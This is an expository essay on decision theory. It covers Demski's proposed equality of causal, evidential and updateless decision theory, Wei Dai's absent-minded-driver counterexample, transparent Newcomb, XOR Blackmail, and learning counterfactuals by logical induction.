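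Suppose ruin is worth −500 and paying is worth −1, and the blackmailer threatens 99.9% of those who would pay and 0.1% of those who would refuse. Functional decision theorists value refusing at 0.001 × (−500) = −0.5 and paying at about −1. But once an agent has received the threat, its evidential values are −500 for refusing and −1 for paying. The agreement requirement, applied at that moment, rules out the functional values. A functional decision theorist has to say that she is comparing policies, and that an agent should compare them as if it hadn't yet received the threat.

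Schwarz's other main objection is that nobody has a good model of supposing a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians do it in proofs by contradiction, but there they accept whatever follows, including absurdities. If functional decision theorists did the same, then supposing a false output would imply that the opaque box is both full and empty. If they don't accept everything that follows, the agent's probabilities become incoherent, because it is certain that the program returns the supposed output and also certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the program doesn't. Joyce's theorem assumes coherent probabilities, so Schwarz doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares can simply adapt it. He also asks whether, when we suppose a different output in one problem, we may still hold fixed what the same procedure returns in another.

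Proof-based theories avoid some of this by letting the agent accept whatever it can prove about each act. They also meet the agreement requirement. If the agent proves "if I do *a*, my utility is *x*" and gives every theorem probability one, then E(U | Act = a) = *x* whenever *a* has positive probability. But such agents take the $5 in the five-and-ten problem and stay off the troll's bridge, so causal and evidential expected values can agree and still lead to bad choices.

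In Stalnaker's and Lewis's semantics, "if *B* were so, *A* would be so" is automatically true when *B* is true in no possible world, which makes every act equally good and equally bad. Philosophers who study impossible antecedents usually add impossible worlds, where some contradictions or mathematical falsehoods hold but not everything does. An agent could then consider the impossible worlds where its program returns *a* and look for the one most like the actual world. This blocks the inference to the round square. But the agent still needs a similarity ordering for impossible worlds, and logic no longer helps to choose one. The agreement requirement could rule out any ordering on which the agent's values differ from its conditional expectations. That fits the subjective theory, on which rational agents may still use different orderings.

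The remaining option is to change the code. Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares don't have the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses *a*", which is false of some agents but not impossible. In Jessica Taylor's similar idea, policy-dependent source code, the agent supposes that if it did *a*, it would have had a program that outputs *a*. A predictor who had read that program would have predicted *a*, so the agent gets the evidential values in Newcomb's problem without supposing anything mathematically false. But an agent that has read its own code must set that knowledge aside and decide which of the many programs that output *a* it would have had. It will abstain from smoking if it imagines a program that a lesion had altered, but it may smoke if it imagines one that the same programmer wrote for a different purpose.

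Taylor's other alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, gives up the assumption that there is a fact about what would have happened. An agent may still need to assign numbers to its options, but it doesn't have to find the true ones.

### Is there an exact answer to find?

All these accounts need a way to separate the agent from the rest of the world. Pearl needs a variable for the act, Kment needs a list of facts that the decision doesn't affect, and functional decision theorists need to know what else depends on the agent's computation. If another machine runs the agent's program with one harmless bug, or a friend reasons in roughly the way the agent does, it is unclear whether the machine's or the friend's choice should also change when the agent imagines choosing differently.

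Demski and Garrabrant point out that a real agent is part of its world. A sceptic could argue that if the agent's boundary is therefore only approximate, "what would happen if I did *a*" has an exact answer only within a simplified model, and there may be no exact theory of counterfactuals to discover. McNamara reaches a milder form of this conclusion from ordinary language. Several similarity relations can fit the same context, and a counterfactual that is true on one and false on another is indeterminate.

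This scepticism is a bigger problem for the search for the true counterfactuals than for the agreement requirement. An agent can check a rough counterfactual estimate against its conditional expectation without knowing the exact boundary between itself and the world. But it must know what counts as its act. For Mennen's exploring agent, the two values of one-boxing disagree if the act is the movement of taking one box. If the act is instead the intention to take one box, the agent never performs it, so the requirement doesn't apply.

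## What does agreement leave unsolved?

What an agent counts as its act also matters because some payoffs depend on its whole policy, meaning what it would do after each possible observation, including those it never makes. In such cases, an agent whose counterfactuals match its evidence perfectly can still do worse than an agent with a different policy.

### Values before and after looking

In transparent Newcomb, a perfect predictor fills the large box only if a simulated agent leaves the small box behind when it sees that both are full. *CDT=EDT=UDT* uses a version in which the small box holds $100 and the large one, if filled, holds $1,000.

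Before it looks, the agent should want a policy of leaving the small box, because that policy earns $1,000 and the policy of taking both earns $100. But once it sees two full boxes, taking both looks better by $100. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, since a perfect predictor would leave the evidential value of taking both undefined. When the agent sees two full boxes, both theories then value taking only the large box at $1,000 and taking both at $1,100. Before looking, an agent that follows either theory can expect 0.01 × $1,100 + 0.99 × $100 = $110, while an agent that would leave the small box can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $100 = $991.

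Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a problem of Derek Parfit's. A driver will rescue a traveller from the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. Both theories would tell him not to pay once he was there, so she predicts that he won't and leaves him to die. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the moral overtones of the rescue explain the difference. They also point out that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in the boxes. On Schwarz's summary, they argue that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Someone who judges each act separately can reply that a traveller already in the city is no longer choosing whether to be rescued.

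Two other standard problems have a similar structure. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent learns that the coin landed tails.

In XOR Blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the house has termites sends the owner a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner would pay on receiving the letter. So an owner who would pay gets the letter only when the house is sound, and an owner who would refuse gets it only when the house has termites. With these illustrative amounts, the three problems compare as follows:

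| Problem and observation | Evidential values after the observation | Values of the policies beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb, two full boxes | one box 1,000, both 1,100 | one box 991, both 110 |
| Counterfactual mugging, tails | pay −100, refuse 0 | pay 4,950, refuse 0 |
| XOR Blackmail, letter arrives | pay −1,000, refuse −1,000,000 | pay −10,990, refuse −10,000 |

In the first two rows, the classical causal values after the observation are the same as the evidential ones, so requiring agreement changes nothing. In XOR Blackmail, requiring agreement leads to a worse choice. A classical causal agent refuses to pay because paying can't remove termites, and refusing is also the better policy. If the agent's counterfactual values have to match its evidential values after the letter arrives, it pays.

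### Demski's proposed three-way equality

An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best before any observation and then carries it out. Demski had treated updatelessness as a separate subject, but in 2019 he proposed that causal, evidential and updateless decision theory might all agree if the agent reasoned correctly about where it was.

One of Demski's reasons for the proposal was his argument from bets, in which he criticised causal agents for being inconsistent over time. But evidential agents are also inconsistent when their choices on one branch of a decision tree affect payoffs on another. Demski asked why an agent should have to avoid only the first kind of inconsistency. His grounds for agreement seemed to him to "point more directly" to updateless decision theory.

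His other reason came from transparent Newcomb. In his theorem about causal graphs, an agent becomes certain of whatever it observes. But an agent looking at two full boxes has reason to doubt what it sees, since it may be the simulated agent. It needs a way to learn from an observation while staying unsure whether the observation is real.

Jessica Taylor had already described a suitable framework in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. A memoryless Cartesian environment starts in some state. At each step, the agent observes something that depends on the state, then chooses an act, which leads to a new state, perhaps with some randomness. When the environment reaches a final state, the agent receives that state's utility. The agent remembers nothing, so it must behave the same way whenever it makes the same observation. "Cartesian" means that the agent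 is sharply separated from its environment. Taylor can represent transparent Newcomb this way if the predictor runs a copy of the agent, because the copy and the real agent are then one agent at two different steps.

Since several states can look alike, the agent needs a rule for judging which one it is in. Philosophers disagree about two such rules, and usually discuss them using the example of Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and can't tell her awakenings apart. Under the self-indication assumption, the probability of being in a state is proportional to the number of times the agent expects to be in it. Her three possible awakenings are then equally likely, so heads has probability ⅓. Under the self-sampling assumption, she gives each whole history its ordinary probability, then divides that equally among her awakenings in it. Heads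 then has probability ½, and each awakening after tails has ¼. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) calls versions of these rules generalized thirding and generalized double halving.

In transparent Newcomb, self-indication can make even a causal agent leave the small box. Suppose the agent expects to take only the large one. It will then see two full boxes once in the simulation and once in reality, so each has probability ½. If it is in the simulation, taking one box leads to $1,000 for the real agent and taking both leads to $100. If it is in reality, one box pays $1,000 and both pay $1,100. One box is therefore worth 1,000, and both are worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 1,100 = 600. (This assumes that the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money.)

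Taylor proves that the best policy always passes this kind of test. Suppose we change a policy so that the agent does *a* slightly more often after some observation. The change applies in every state that produces that observation, so the change in expected utility is the gain from doing *a* in each of those states, weighted by how often the agent expects to be there. These weights are proportional to the self-indication probabilities. If a causal agent following the policy would rather do *a*, the small change must improve the policy, so the policy wasn't the best one.

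Caspar Oesterheld replied to Taylor's post with a similar result for evidential agents that use self-sampling. Demski combined the two results into the equation in his title. Under that equation, causal decision theory with self-indication, evidential decision theory with self-sampling, and updateless decision theory would be equivalent.

### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the standard test case in 1997. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The road has two exits that look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. The first exit is worth 0, the second leads home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he can expect

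4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest when *p* is ⅔, which gives 4/3, as *The Absent-Minded Driver Problem Redux* (2017) also reports.

A causal driver who uses self-indication has no reason to depart from this plan. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second ⅔ of the time, so on seeing an exit he gives probability ⅗ to the first and ⅖ to the second. Continuing is worth 2 on average from the first exit and 1 from the second, so its expected value is ⅗ × 2 + ⅖ × 1 = 1.6. Exiting has the same expected value, ⅗ × 0 + ⅖ × 4 = 1.6.

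An evidential driver who uses self-sampling divides each history's probability among the exits he sees in it, then adds the parts back together. The division cancels out, so he values each *p* at 4*p* − 3*p*² and also chooses ⅔.

The two drivers can follow the same policy, but one expects 1.6 from it on seeing an exit, while the other expects 4/3. They also start from different beliefs about where they are. Demski's bookmaker enforces a stronger kind of agreement, between two values calculated from the same beliefs. Demski said he wasn't sure how the argument from bets would work for agents that don't know where they are.

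Giving both theories the same rule can't fix this. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) discusses an agent that, like Sleeping Beauty, wakes once after heads and twice after tails. Choosing Left pays 5 after heads, and choosing Right pays 2 at each awakening after tails. On average, always choosing Left earns 2.5 and always choosing Right earns 2. But an evidential agent that uses self-indication values Left at ⅓ × 5 = 5/3 and Right at ⅔ × 4 = 8/3, so it chooses Right. It counts the second awakening twice, once in the probability of tails and once by treating its choice as evidence of what it does at the other awakening.

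### Wei Dai's counterexample

Wei Dai, who originally proposed updateless decision theory, objected to the three-way equality by changing the driver's payoffs. The first exit is now worth 1, the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. The driver should obviously continue. But a causal driver who uses self-indication can settle on any of three policies:

| Probability of continuing | Expected payoff in advance | Causal value of continuing | Causal value of exiting |
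|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ¼ | 0.875 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

If the driver expects always to exit, he is sure he is at the first exit. He thinks that if he continued just this once, he would still leave the road at the second exit and get nothing. So he exits and gets 1, although he could have had 2. The policy in the middle row is even worse, with the lowest expected payoff of any probability of continuing.

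An evidential driver continues, because continuing now is evidence that he will also continue at the other exit, which looks the same, and so he compares 2 with 1. The updateless driver also continues. So the causal theory allows policies that the other two rule out, and the equality fails.

Demski's post acknowledged that a causal agent may follow worse policies as well as the best ones. But he thought this mattered only for a later version of updateless decision theory, in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Dai's example shows that even the original version does better than the causal theory. Dai added that evidential agents coordinate only when they make the same observation, while updateless agents can probably also coordinate when their observations differ. Demski corrected the post to withdraw the equation. He later said he no longer endorsed the direction the post proposed,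 though he would be excited if someone found a version that worked.

A causal theorist could try to preserve the equality by telling the driver to pick the best of his stable policies. This gives the right answer, but it requires the driver to compare policies by the payoffs he would expect from them in advance, which is what updateless decision theorists already recommend.

Later work suggests that the difficulty is general. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) extends self-indication to problems where other agents imitate or predict the agent imperfectly. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with Theodora, who cooperates only if she decides to do so twice. For each decision, Theodora simulates Dorothea three times, then chooses to cooperate with probability 5/6 if at least two of the simulations cooperate and 1/6 otherwise. Dorothea's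 expected payoff is highest, at about 2.19, if she cooperates with probability 0.88, and lowest, at about 1.68, if she cooperates with probability 0.36. Both policies are stable for a causal agent, and so is always defecting.

The paper proves that the best policy is among the stable ones if the other agents' behaviour depends smoothly on the agent's policy. The theorem doesn't cover a predictor who reacts abruptly, for example by filling one box only if the agent is more than 50% likely not to take the other box.

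One practical reason to accept a merely stable policy is that it can be easier to compute than the best one. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies how hard it is to compute good policies for forgetful agents. For a single agent, finding even an approximately best policy is as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP, which have no known fast method. If moderate precision is enough, a computer can find a stable causal policy in polynomial time, but that policy may be poor, as Dai's driver shows.

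### Learning from what the predictor does

Transparent Newcomb also gave Demski a reason for hope about learning counterfactuals. He had long been pessimistic because an agent never sees the results of acts it doesn't take. But in this problem, the predictor responds to what the agent would have done, and the agent sees that response.

Suppose an agent that decides by logical induction plays many rounds against a perfect predictor. It sees a full large box only in rounds when it leaves the small one, so it becomes nearly certain that it leaves the small box whenever it sees that both are full. It never observes what happens if it takes two full boxes, so a wealthy trader's bets can set its estimate of that action's value, as in the futarchy hack. If the trader bets that taking both would be wonderful, the agent's usual policy is to take both. It then finds the large box full only when it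 is about to leave the small one as an experiment, so it still becomes nearly certain that it leaves the small box when it sees that both are full.

Demski thinks the agent already has the data to correct these beliefs. First, it can run its own program with "two full boxes" as the observation, record what the program does, and learn that it would usually take both. Second, it can compare this result with its payoff in each round. In rounds when the program would take both, the large box is empty and the agent gets $100. In rounds when the program would leave the small box, the agent gets $1,000. After enough rounds of each kind, the agent could easily notice the pattern.

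This pattern is hard to use at the moment of choice. When the agent sees two full boxes and considers taking both, the relevant rounds are those in which it found the large box empty, but conditioning on what it sees discards them. To learn from those rounds, it has to treat "I would take both if I saw two full boxes" as a fact about its policy and temporarily ignore what it sees. The data may therefore show the agent which policy is better without giving it a reason to follow that policy once it has looked.

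Logical induction makes this harder. An updateless agent judges policies by a fixed set of starting beliefs, while a logical inductor keeps revising its beliefs as it thinks. The inductor also has no natural way to doubt its own calculations. If one of its traders computes a digit of π, the inductor accepts the digit and can't account for the possibility that it is in a simulation where someone has tampered with the calculation. Demski wanted agents to learn which observations to take seriously, but he hadn't managed to combine the two sources of data in a working algorithm and suspected he was missing a component.

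Even a working algorithm might need many similar rounds to learn from. An owner who receives only one letter about termites has no earlier letters, so she would have to find the pattern by reasoning about the predictor, if she can.

### Can we solve counterfactuals first?

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski divides decision theory into three problems. The first is counterfactuals, which includes the original Newcomb problem, the five-and-ten problem, Troll Bridge and Death in Damascus. The second is logical updatelessness, which includes XOR Blackmail, transparent Newcomb, Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging. The third is reasoning about other agents, as in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. He thinks only the second and third will remain if the details of his proposal work out. He has many reservations about updateless reasoning and worries that it could make the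 third problem harder, but he knows of no better hope for the second.

The division makes sense for the first list. In those problems, what the agent observes before choosing doesn't depend on what it would choose, so choosing an act is equivalent to choosing a policy. Researchers can therefore test the agreement requirement without first settling whether agents should be updateless.

The first two problems are less clearly separate. In XOR Blackmail, the agent pays if its causal and evidential values must agree after the letter arrives. If it compares policies before the letter arrives, the two values can agree and it refuses to pay. So to apply the agreement requirement, we have to know when the agent should calculate its values, which is a question about updatelessness. Demski argued in 2019 that the two problems couldn't be separated. In 2021 he separated them again, but warned that none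 of his proposals would handle counterfactual mugging.

An updateless agent may also have to bet differently. When it sees two full boxes and faces the 99% reliable predictor, it acts on its policy values of 991 and 110, but it now believes that the two acts would earn 1,000 and 1,100. If it still bet according to those beliefs and gave taking both some probability, Demski's bookmaker could profit from the gap between 110 and 1,100. To avoid this, the agent would also have to choose its bets by the policy that looked best in advance. (This is an inference from the betting argument, which Demski didn't extend to updateless agents.)

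Reasoning about other agents overlaps with both of the other problems. In Appel's game of chicken, an agreement test rules out a mistaken hypothesis about the other driver, which is part of what Demski assigns to the third problem. Dai's driver, who always exits, has failed to coordinate with himself. Taylor compares policies like this driver's to poor equilibria, in which no player can improve the result by changing strategy alone, in games where all the players share a goal. Better counterfactuals for a single act wouldn't help the driver, because he is right that continuing at only one exit would earn him nothing.
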